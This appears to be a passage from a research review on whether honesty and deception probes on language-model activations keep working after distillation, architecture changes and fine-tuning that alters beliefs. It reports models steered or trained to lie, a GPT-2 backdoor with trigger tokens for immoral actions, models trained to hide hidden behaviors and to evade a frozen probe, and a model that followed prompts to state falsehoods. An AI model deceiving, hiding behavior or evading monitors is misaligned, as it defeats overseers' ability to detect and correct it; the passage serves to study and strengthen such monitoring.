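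There is some evidence that a model's reasoning and its final answer can disagree. When Wang and colleagues pushed QwQ-32B's activations along their deception direction, the model sometimes reasoned to an honest answer and then gave a false one. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed those lies. But the researchers caused these lies by altering the activations, so ordinary training may not produce the same pattern.

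Other results suggest that the failures overlap. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could identify responses in which a hint had led a model to abandon an answer it gave ten times out of ten without the hint. Leaving the reasoning in the transcript raised every probe's AUROC on the two model families where they tried it. A probe that benefits from informative reasoning may do worse if training makes the reasoning uninformative. The extra training stage that Anwar and colleagues tested helped both reasoning monitors and activation probes predict unsafe behavior, which also suggests that the two depend partly on the same thing.

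The hint test would be a good way to measure the overlap, because its labels come from the model's answers without the hint rather than from its reasoning. A researcher could run a reasoning monitor on the same responses and count the switched answers that both the monitor and the probe miss.

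## Can a probe survive distillation or a change of architecture?

When a developer replaces a model with one of a different design, the old probe usually can't run on the new model. A probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 8,192 weights, one for each entry of the residual stream, so it doesn't fit a model whose residual stream has 4,096. Even if two separately trained models have the same width, entry 100 in one has no particular relation to entry 100 in the other. Reading the new model's beliefs then depends on whether the developer can train a new probe or translate the old one.

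Newly trained truth probes work on at least one non-transformer architecture. Probes translated from one model to another often keep most of their ranking ability, but the results for truth and deception are uneven and come from small models.

### What distillation preserves

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The student is often smaller. DistilGPT2, which *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares with its teacher GPT-2, has six layers instead of twelve. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $v$ at position $t$, the loss is the divergence between them:

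$$\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x_{<t})} .$$

It is zero only when the two distributions match everywhere. In practice, developers often soften both distributions first and add the ordinary next-token loss.

But even with a loss of zero, the teacher's probe might not work on the student, because very different activations can produce the same outputs, as happens with the quantization methods that rotate the residual stream.

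Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that at the final layer the difference can't be much worse than a rotation. A model gets its token scores by multiplying its final activation $h$ by a matrix $U$. Take two models with the same final width and identical scores, so that $U'h' = Uh$ for every input. If the columns of $U'$ are independent, multiplying both sides by $(U'^{\top}U')^{-1}U'^{\top}$ gives

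$$h' = (U'^{\top}U')^{-1}U'^{\top}U\,h .$$

One model's final activation is therefore a fixed linear function of the other's. If the activations also span all the available dimensions, this function is invertible, so a developer could convert the teacher's probe exactly. Lee and Kondor also show that roughly equal outputs imply a roughly linear relation between the activations.

The theorem doesn't apply to the middle layers, where truth probes tend to work best. A narrower student also generally can't match its teacher's scores exactly, because its scores can vary in fewer dimensions.

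Distillation can also produce a student that does not represent the truth anywhere. Suppose the teacher is a shop assistant that calls a heater "safe" with a probability of 0.99 when it is safe and 0.90 when it has a dangerous fault, and otherwise says "faulty". If the two cases are equally common, a student that ignores the fault does best by always giving "safe" a probability of 0.945. Its average KL divergence from the teacher is only 0.022 nats, so learning the difference would barely reduce its loss. If the teacher said "safe" with a probability of 0.99 in both cases, the student could copy the lie perfectly without representing the fault, and a deception probe would have no hidden knowledge to detect.

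A real student is trained on much more text than this, and may learn about faults elsewhere. But a teacher's outputs leave out some of what it represents. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), small neural networks that read a teacher's activations answered benchmark questions more accurately than the teacher did. Students also learned more from those networks' predictions than from the teacher's own answers.

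*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) directly compares teacher and student, but not on truth. It trained new probes on both for six properties of a text, such as whether it is in French, contains code or discusses medicine. The probes could still detect all six in a student only 128 entries wide, and accuracy changed by an average of 1.27 percentage points. These properties are easy to recognise from a text's vocabulary, and a student needs most of them to predict the next word. Whether a statement is true is harder for a small model to judge. None of these studies tested a truth or deception probe on both a teacher and a student trained to match its probabilities.

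### "Distilled" reasoning models

Developers also call a model "distilled" when they fine-tune it on a stronger model's text. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. These models keep the width, layers and tokenizer of their base models, so a probe trained on the base model still runs on them, although a probe trained on R1, the teacher, would not.

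*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives the fullest test, using the harmful-request probes described earlier. The last column gives the angle between the base and distilled models' average difference vectors (unsafe minus safe prompts).

| Base model | AUROC on base | Frozen probe on distilled | Refit probe on distilled | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
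| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The fine-tuning changed the models a lot. In a preliminary run, the average cosine similarity between activations for the same prompt before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. Yet the frozen probes ranked prompts about as well as before, and refitting them improved ranking performance by at most 0.033.

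If the noise were round, as in the earlier worked example, rotations of this size would leave the frozen probe with 82 to 86% of the refit probe's d′. The frozen probe kept 88 to 98%, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect its output. Distillation rotated the safety direction by about as much as it rotated 38 other directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

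The decision threshold survived distillation less well. The probes flagged 29 to 42% of a separate set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the distilled ones.

The evidence for honesty probes is only indirect. Du and colleagues found that truth probes for simple facts survived ordinary SFT, and this kind of distillation is SFT on unusually long responses. It is reasonable to expect the same probes to work after such distillation at a suitable layer, but nobody in these studies tried one.

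### Translating a probe into another model

When the two models have different widths, the developer can fit a map between them using essentially Duan's label-free realignment. The developer runs the same texts through both models and uses least squares to fit a matrix $A$ that converts new activations into old ones. Here $A$ isn't square, so the translated probe weights $A^{\top}w$ have the right length for the new model.

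The developer must also decide which activations to pair. If the tokenizers differ, a word may be one token in one model and three in the other, so the simplest choice is to pair the activations at the end of each prompt. The layers may not match one to one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a method that learns the correspondence between layers instead of fixing it by hand.

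In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data learn much the same features, and that each model's activations are a different linear compression of those features. If so, a linear map can convert one model's activations to another's, except for features that one of the models has dropped. They supported this by transferring steering vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one.

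But a map that works well for one property may work badly for another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used similar maps to transfer vectors that make Gemma answer in a chosen language. The transfer succeeded almost fully for some languages and almost not at all for the rest. *SharedSAE* (2026) fitted one dictionary of features to four models. In 88 of 90 cases, a single description worked for a feature in all four models, but the models partly differed in what they computed with the features.

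Another reason to test each property separately is that least squares gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If honesty accounts for a tiny part of the variation, the fitted map can look accurate overall and still fail to preserve it.

### How much accuracy survives translation

The best average result comes from *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which gives each model its own pair of maps into and out of a shared space. Probes for nine properties, trained in that space on four models, had an average AUROC of 0.966. On OLMo, a model added later, the same probes scored 0.959 without refitting. But an average over nine properties can't show how an honesty probe would perform.

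Bakker and Louizos transfer probes without fitting a map. Their probes, described earlier, take as input the angles between an activation and several hundred reference examples. For transfer between different models, the researchers join the activations from all layers into one long vector, so they don't need to match layers. The probe then receives one angle per reference example, whatever the model's width or depth.

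One study tested probes for the correct answer to multiple-choice questions on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two-option questions, moving a probe to another model barely affected its average AUROC on the knowledge tests MMLU (0.962 to 0.959) and SciQ (0.994 to 0.992). On TruthfulQA, the average fell from 0.891 to 0.725. Choosing the source model whose probes transferred best raised the TruthfulQA average only to 0.731.

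The TruthfulQA result probably matters most for honesty. A model usually chooses the correct option on easy science questions, so a probe could succeed there by reading which option the model is about to choose. On TruthfulQA, misconceptions more often lead the model to choose a wrong option. This would explain the pattern, although the questions differ in other ways too. A probe trained on each model could still read the correct answer, so the failure was in transferring a probe from one model to another.

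Lee and Kondor address such failures by aligning only the part of the activations that a chosen set of probes can read. They moved safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labels from Mistral. Their method can also flag a monitor that the alignment doesn't cover. This warning would be useful for an honesty probe, since a developer may have few confirmed lies from the new model to test it on.

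Of these transfer studies, only *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested deception probes. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, and each probe's input was how similar an activation was to those for 48 neutral prompts. Each model answered questions about 24 facts honestly and also lied about them in a role-play. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. When the training lies came from the role-play and the test lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, the mean was 0.821.

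But the instruction to lie made the prompts longer, about 73 tokens instead of 43. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 failed or reversed, and the Qwen probe's AUROC on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the padding, so the padding itself may have caused the reversal. Even in the other two models, the probes may detect an instruction to lie rather than deception, as von Klinski and colleagues found with persona prompts.

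The problem is much easier when the models have a common ancestor. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on every attention head to tell answers that fit the supplied context from invented ones, then scored each head by its probe's accuracy. The heads' scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 between a language model and versions that developers had extended to process images. In a harder comparison that used different datasets for different models, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family but only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B.

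This shows that a developer who adds image input can reuse the choice of heads, but it doesn't show that the old probe weights still work. Choi and colleagues did transfer weights between the unrelated pair, Vicuna and Mistral. Rotating Vicuna's probe weights to align them with Mistral's raised the correlation with Mistral's own scores from 0.10 to 0.31, still far below the correlations within a model family.

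A developer can avoid translation by keeping the old model and running the new model's responses through it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes for invented names and facts typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when they scored text from another model. This approach requires running a second model. Because the probe uses the old model's activations, it could also miss a lie about something that only the new model knows.

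### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If $g_i(h)$ is the weight that the router gives to expert $E_i$, the layer computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i(h)\, E_i(h) .$$

The result still goes into a residual stream, so a probe can read the same kind of vector as before. The deception probes in *AgentDecept* ranked transcripts well on one such model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Boppana and colleagues ran probes that predict a model's eventual answer on two others, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

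All of these were new probes. The closest evidence for transfer from an ordinary model is *VERS* (2026), which mapped a direction for expressed doubt from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into larger ones. Steering with it reduced doubt at every size tested, including a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. The study had to tune the steering strength for each model, and it did not test whether the direction can classify anything.

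The router could make frozen probes less stable under fine-tuning, because a small change in an activation can switch a token to a different expert and so greatly change the layer's output. None of these studies tested this prediction.

### State-space and hybrid models

An ordinary transformer uses attention to look back at every earlier token. A state-space model such as Mamba instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, the state $S_t$, and updates it at each token. In simplified form,

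$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t S_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input and $y_t$ is the output it uses to update the residual stream. A probe can read the residual stream as usual, or it can read the state.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested truth probes on Mamba 2.8B and on BTLM-3B, a transformer with the same pretraining data. Following Mallen and colleagues, they fine-tuned the models on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions that mentioned Bob.

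Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer, while difference-of-means probes scored 0.78 and 0.75. Results varied far more between tasks than between models. On Mamba, logistic regression scored 0.97 for judging a text's sentiment but about 0.5 for squaring numbers and modular addition. The transformer's probes did no better on those two tasks.

So a truth probe trained afresh can work about as well on Mamba as on a similar transformer. Paulo and colleagues probed only the residual stream in this test, but they also found that changing a model's recurrent state could steer its behavior. That state might also hold a fact that the model isn't using at the current token, and a residual stream probe could miss it.

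Hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space layers. None of these studies tests a truth or deception probe on one. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) describes how to turn a transformer into a hybrid by replacing attention layers and then distilling from the original. This conversion would make a good test because it can leave the residual stream's width unchanged, so a researcher could run the original model's truth probe on the hybrid and compare it with a probe refit on the hybrid.

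### Recurrent depth and reasoning in continuous vectors

A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can use more computation on a hard question without having more layers. A probe's developer would have to choose an iteration as well as a position in the block. If the deployed model runs for more iterations than it did when the developer fitted the probe, it may produce activations unlike any used to fit the probe. None of these studies tests truth or deception probes on a model of this design.

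Some models reason in continuous vectors instead of written text. In the Coconut design, the model feeds its last activation back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. After several of these steps, it writes an answer. People can't read the vectors, so a probe on them may be the only direct check on how the model reached its answer.

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tried this with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. Ramjee probed for immoral reasoning rather than dishonesty. The model was trained on stories about social situations, with two added trigger tokens, T and O. It learned to follow immoral reasoning with a moral action when T appeared alone, and with an immoral action when T and O appeared together. O alone changed nothing.

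The training mostly worked. The model chose moral actions in 91.7% of cases with T alone and 12.4% with both triggers. Ramjee then trained a probe at each of six thoughts to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only O, where the model's answers differed. Ramjee tested whether the same probes could tell prompts with T from prompts with no trigger, when the model almost always gave moral answers to both.

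| Thought | AUROC when answers differed (training comparison) | AUROC when answers were similar (transfer test) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.978 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.724 |
| 6 | 0.943 | 0.651 |

Ramjee concludes that the model plans the immoral action early and then suppresses it, and recommends monitoring the model's first thoughts. This pattern would be the opposite of the heater example, where only the answer tokens revealed which response was a lie.

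A simpler explanation may be that the probe detected trigger T itself, which appeared in every positive example, in both training and the test, and in no negative one. The trigger's trace could fade as the model moves toward its answer. A researcher could test this explanation by adding a third trigger that has no effect on the model's reasoning and checking whether the probe responds to it.

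## What happens to a probe when training changes what the model believes?

Training can change what a model treats as true. A truth probe that accurately tracks the model's beliefs will then seem to fail if a developer grades it against the facts. In the few experiments on this, truth probes followed false beliefs that researchers trained into a model, as long as the beliefs were reasonably plausible. But one truth probe also followed claims that the model was only prompted to accept, so a changed score doesn't prove that the model's belief has changed.

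### Why an accurate probe can look broken

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a version of Llama to believe that the usual temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is actually 350°F. Suppose a truth probe now scores "Cakes usually bake at 450°F" as true and the same sentence with 350°F as false. Both scores are wrong about cakes, but if the training worked, they match what the model believes.

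Let $a$ be the share of statements on which the probe matches the model's belief, and $q$ the share on which that belief contradicts the facts. If the probe misreads both kinds of belief equally often, its accuracy against the facts is

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)\,q .$$

With $a = 0.95$ and no false beliefs, the accuracy is 95%. If training gives the model false beliefs about a fifth of the statements, the accuracy drops to 77%, although the probe reads beliefs exactly as well as before. On a test set made up only of falsehoods the model was trained to believe, the accuracy would be 5%. A probe that still scored every statement by the old facts, whatever the model now believed, would get 100%, so grading against the facts can favor a probe that is worse at reading beliefs.

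Teaching a model new facts causes the same problem. If a developer trains a model on recent news and it learns that a country has a new leader, an accurate probe will appear wrong when scored against last year's test labels.

Training can also change what a model treats as acceptable. For example, a developer might train a model to withhold information from users who seem to be harming animals. If the model learns to treat this as proper conduct, it may no longer represent the withholding as deception, so a deception probe could give it a lower score. This is speculative, because the experiments below tested factual beliefs, not values.

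Because a deception probe shouldn't flag sincere falsehoods, a developer also has to check the model's answers against the facts.

### Teaching a model false facts

The standard way to train a belief into a model is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Researchers use a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where a claim is true. They then train the target model to predict the text, much as in pretraining.

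Slocum and colleagues used SDF on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, training it on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web documents for each claim. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, they asserted the claims in a system prompt and, separately, edited the model's weights with AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts.

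They refitted a truth probe to the changed model's activations at layer 35, using 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions, so its training data didn't include the false claim. They counted the claim as believed only if the probe scored it as true and the real fact as false.

SDF achieved this at a high rate for most claims, though not for the most implausible ones. The system prompt also achieved high rates, but the beliefs it produced were much less stable. When the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it really believed, the prompted model gave up many of its claims, while the SDF model mostly kept them. The truth probe had given similar results for claims that the model would defend and claims that it would readily abandon. The probe may have been reading what counts as true in the current context, which a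 prompt can change without training.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for signs that the model still represented the trained-in claims as false. They trained 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama-3.1-8B and included 20 other facts that they had not trained in. They then fitted a linear probe on 59 of these 60 topics, this time labelling the trained-in falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining topic.

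The probe still identified most of the false claims. But with SDF, it missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers found no linear signal that both separated these plausible claims from genuine knowledge and worked on new topics.

Even where the probe succeeded, the model may have believed the claim. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, so it could have recognised the style of the documents from which the model learned the claim. The true trained-in facts partly control for this, since a probe that only detected synthetic training would have marked them as false too.

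### A frozen probe on newly trained beliefs

Slocum's standard truth probe was fitted after training, so it can't show whether an older probe would have followed the change. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* applies frozen probes to models trained with SDF. It compares two ways of doing the training. One trains the finished assistant directly. The other, called grafting, trains a LoRA adapter on the base model and then adds it to the assistant:

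$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta_{\text{base}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for a model's weights and $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ for the change learned on the base model.

In the main experiment, each training run used roughly 40,000 documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI model from a fictional company called Nexus Research. The documents are meant to instil a hidden behavior, such as promoting animal welfare or cheating on programming tests, but they also teach the model being trained that PRISM-4 and Nexus Research are real.

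The researchers fitted the truth probe on the unmodified assistant, using 1,600 statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts. They validated it by training on three topics and testing on the fourth. The mean AUROC was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B, although Qwen's worst result was 0.615. They then applied the frozen probe to statements such as "Nexus Research exists in the real world" in each trained model.

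These are the probe's average estimates, in percent, that an entity is real. They cover the four Llama-3.3-70B training runs, each with a different hidden behavior:

| Entities | Unmodified | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus Research and PRISM-4 | 50 | 66 | 57–58 |
| Real people, places and things | 71 | 66 | 58 |
| Well-known fiction | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Other made-up names | 42 | 45 | 47 |

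After both kinds of training, the probe scored the made-up names Nexus Research and PRISM-4 about as high as real entities. A general shift in scores can't explain this, because scores for the other made-up names rose much less and scores for real entities fell. The frozen probe's scores seem to have changed with the model's new belief, which makes them factually wrong for these two names.

That interpretation depends on the probe still working, so the researchers measured how its performance changed on the factual statements about cities, translations and other topics. Its AUROC started at 1.000 on all three models. On Llama, it fell to 0.999 after grafting and to 0.964 after direct training. On Qwen, it fell to 0.991 after grafting and to about 0.98 after direct training. It stayed at 1.000 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

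These figures may understate the drift. The drift test probably reused the probe's training statements, because the starting AUROC of 1.000 matches the probe's score on those statements and is higher than its score on held-out topics. The drift was also larger when the statements appeared in a chat. With a system prompt mentioning PRISM-4, the AUROC on Qwen fell from 0.966 to 0.915 after grafting and to 0.871 after direct training.

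The probe did worse on entities than on ordinary facts. On the unmodified Qwen model, its AUROC for telling real entities from fictional and made-up ones was 0.844, which fell to 0.753 after grafting and 0.649 after direct training. A second stage of fine-tuning, which taught the grafted and directly trained models to conceal their hidden behavior, then raised it to about 0.91 in both. On Llama, the AUROC barely changed, even though direct training cut the gap between real and made-up entities in the table from 29 points to 11. A developer who grafts a belief onto a model may therefore be able to keep using an old probe that direct training would have damaged, but this depends on the model.

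The probe and the model's answers sometimes disagreed. After direct training, Llama's answers rated unrelated made-up entities 71% likely to be real on average, up from 21%, while the probe's estimate for made-up names rose only from 42% to 47%. The model's answers may have changed more than its beliefs. But the answers still rated real entities higher, at 93%, and the probe also ranked them above made-up ones, so the two scales may just respond differently to the same change.

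The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B on five false facts, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. The model's answers agreed with the false facts 93% of the time after direct training and 82% after grafting, compared with 10% before training. The researchers measured these beliefs only from the model's answers, so the results don't show whether a frozen truth probe would follow a false fact as it followed the fictional company.

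### Models trained to give false answers

Earlier work had suggested that a model trained to say false things would still represent the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make errors only when a prompt mentioned "Bob", and found that probes on the middle layers could usually still find the correct answer.

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC for the truth were 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.15 in untruthful ones, recovering 89% would mean an AUROC of about 0.86. On questions harder than those in the probe's training data, the best method recovered 75% of the gap.

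Training encouraged these models to keep representing the truth, because the same weights had to produce false answers when Bob was mentioned and correct answers when he wasn't. SDF doesn't encourage this. Neither does fine-tuning that rewards only false answers, although the model may still represent the truth because removing that representation would take extra changes to the weights. The models that learned to bluff under reinforcement learning were closer to Mallen's case, since their activations still distinguished most of the puzzles they answered falsely.

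*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* tests fine-tuning on false answers alone, using five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct answers and another on plausible but incorrect ones, mostly using a few hundred questions from TruthfulQA. The researcher then trained new probes to distinguish the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's.

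Before fine-tuning, the best probes separated correct from incorrect examples with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the model. After fine-tuning, they reached 0.9997 to 1.000, a gain of 0.16 to 0.28. This gain doesn't necessarily mean that learning to give false answers makes dishonesty easier to detect.

The researcher warns against that conclusion. After fine-tuning, the two sets of activations came from different models, so a probe could succeed by detecting which model the activations came from. The earlier control, with two fine-tunes on random subsets of data, showed that this is easy. The direction separating those two control models had little overlap with the honesty direction (average cosine below 0.05). But when the researcher removed the separating direction, the honesty probe's log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, rose by 4 to 23%.

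A low cosine doesn't rule out the problem either. Each pair of fine-tuned models may differ in its own way, so the honest and dishonest copies could differ in a recognisable way that the control pair does not.

The probes generalised almost perfectly to school and college subjects in four of the five models, but their AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions. The study concludes that the probes depended heavily on wording. The drop is harder to interpret because the models in the rewording test may have been fine-tuned with different settings from those in the main experiment.

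The probe's labels in this experiment recorded which kind of training a model had received, not what the model believed. Even a perfect probe therefore wouldn't show that the dishonest copy still knew the correct answers. To look for that knowledge, a researcher could apply a truth probe trained on the original model to the dishonest copy and check whether the probe still scored the correct answers as true.

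### Telling a changed belief from a changed report

Suppose a model starts saying that cakes bake at 450°F, and its developer wants to know whether it believes this. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If the model believes it | If it only reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about safety rules in a bakery | The rules suit a 450°F oven | The rules suit a 350°F oven |
| Apply a truth probe fitted on unrelated facts | "450°F" scores as true | "450°F" scores as false |
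| Ask for a program to control a smart oven | The program uses 450°F | The program uses 350°F |

Slocum and colleagues ran versions of all of these tests, and their results show how each can mislead.

*Related questions* are good for exposing a memorised answer, because the model has to work out a consequence that may never have appeared in training. For example, the researchers asked models to estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly on such questions, but SDF and prompted models usually gave answers that fitted the false claim. A model can evidently work out the consequences of a claim that it will soon abandon. Failing these questions is ambiguous too, since a model may believe a claim without connecting it to oven maintenance.

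The developer also needs the original model's answers for comparison. The unmodified Llama often favored the false version of recent events, because the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising.

*A probe fitted on unrelated facts* can't have learned the new claim from its labels, but it may have learned to detect the expected answer instead of the truth, as Jayabahu's ally-fit probe did. Training a model to say "450°F" could then change the probe's score without changing the model's belief. To check for this, the developer can instruct the model to lie about other facts. If the probe still detects those lies but scores the cake claim as true, it is less likely that training changed only what the model says.

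The unrelated facts may not be a fixed reference point, because training on one subject can change beliefs about others. In the grafting study, direct training raised the probability Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. If a probe starts making mistakes on control statements, the developer has to check whether the model's beliefs about those statements have also changed.

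*Behavior where the fact matters* is the most relevant test for deployment because it shows whether the claim affects what the model does. It is weaker evidence about belief, since prompted models also acted on the false claims in practical tasks, and a model may use a figure because it thinks the user or developer wants it to.

The developer can make pretending harder by giving the model reasons to drop the claim. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against each claim over four turns. The SDF models usually kept asserting the claim, while the prompted models often dropped it. In a separate test, letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering had almost no effect on its trained-in beliefs.

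A model's persistence in defending a claim is evidence of belief only if nobody trained the model to persist. The second training stage in the grafting study taught models to deny their hidden behavior when questioned, and a model trained that way could also defend a claim that it represents as false.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another way to look for hidden knowledge. The method trains a separate persona within the model, which can draw on the model's internal states when it reports what the model knows. The persona could reveal a truth that the main assistant withholds, but its answers are also reports, which its training may affect.

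Sometimes the tests disagree because the model's belief depends on the context. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the inverse cube law of gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. A truth probe could reasonably score the law as true in the first case and false in the second. To grade the probe on such a model, the developer would need a separate label for each context.

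## How should a developer check honesty probes during training?

A developer can choose a fixed set of test examples before training starts, then run the old probe and a newly fitted one on them at each checkpoint. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to notice a serious loss of ranking ability, but checking a strict decision threshold takes thousands of honest responses. The hardest part is finding fresh examples of the model lying, which the developer needs to fit a new probe but may not have.

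The procedure below combines precautions from work on truth and deception with steps that Duan and Shire and Kim used on probes for other properties. It has not been fully tested on an honesty probe.

### Before training starts

The developer first fixes the probe, its threshold, and the layer and tokens it reads. Choosing the layer later makes the probe look better than it is, because some layer will usually have done well by luck. The developer then collects four kinds of example:

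- Honest and deceptive responses that every checkpoint will read word for word. Because the text stays the same, any change in the scores comes from the model.
- Prompts that lead the model to say something it does not hold true. The model answers these afresh at each checkpoint.
- Tasks with a known answer, including some where the reward or the instructions favor a false one. Without these, a probe could pass by tracking the expected answer.
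- Several thousand ordinary honest responses, for checking the threshold.

The MASK benchmark is one source of prompts that lead a model to contradict itself. It compares what a model says under pressure with the belief it states without that pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on 904 MASK prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models because it more readily followed system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model recognised in its reasoning that these claims were false, which is good evidence that it was not simply mistaken. The developer also needs honest answers given under similar system prompts, because otherwise a probe could score well by detecting the type of prompt instead of dishonesty.

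The developer uses part of this set to fit new probes and keeps the rest for testing. Near-duplicates should stay on the same side of the split, as in Shire and Kim's later experiments. The language model itself must not train on the test examples, which are easy to miss in its training data. Shire and Kim searched the opening prompts of one fine-tuning dataset for their test items and removed the matches, but more items appeared in later turns of the conversations. By step 400, the model had trained on 763 of them.

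### At each checkpoint

1. Run the fixed texts through the new checkpoint and score them with the frozen probe. Record its AUROC, and its recall and false positive rate at the old threshold.
2. Fit a new probe at the same layer and record its AUROC on the test examples.
3. Have the model answer the pressure prompts and known-answer tasks again. Record how often it makes false claims, and what it answers to the same questions without pressure.
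4. Score these new responses with both probes.

The developer should calculate AUROC separately for each kind of lie. Suppose sycophantic lies make up a tenth of the lies in the test set, and the probe's AUROC on them falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The overall AUROC would then fall by only 0.045, which is too small to count as a big drop by Duan's criteria.

Shire and Kim deliberately caused this kind of failure by training models to hide one category of harmful prompt from a frozen probe. For one of the three categories they tried, the probe missed many more harmful prompts in three of five runs, but its overall AUROC and estimated false positive rate did not reveal the problem. Testing the probe on a separate set of 47 to 99 labelled prompts per category did reveal it in all three runs.

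The prompt format should also stay the same where possible. Shire and Kim's probe flagged about ten times as many safe but dangerous-sounding prompts on the SFT version of OLMo-2 as on the base version. But the input had also changed from raw text to a chat template, so they couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the new weights.

It makes sense to check the probes several times near the start of each training stage and again at the end. In Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles, honesty collapsed within 40 steps, and Shire and Kim's thresholds were furthest off at step 25, the earliest step they measured. Shire and Kim also cite a study that followed frozen probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refit probes in that study appeared after the supervised stage.

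A developer needs to test the probe directly, because it can get worse even when the old and new activations are very similar. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity score was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false positive rate of Shire and Kim's probe for harmful prompts roughly tripled.

### Which repair to choose

The hypothetical results below show which repair to use for each pattern. They are based on normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes, so an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

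| Frozen AUROC | Refit AUROC | Recall at old threshold | False positives | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 1% | Keep the probe |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 69% | 3.4% | Set a new threshold |
| 0.86 | 0.95 | 21% | 1% | Realign or retrain the probe |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 13% | 1% | Check the model's beliefs, then try other layers; withdraw the probe if nothing works |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 50% | 1% | Check the examples used for refitting |

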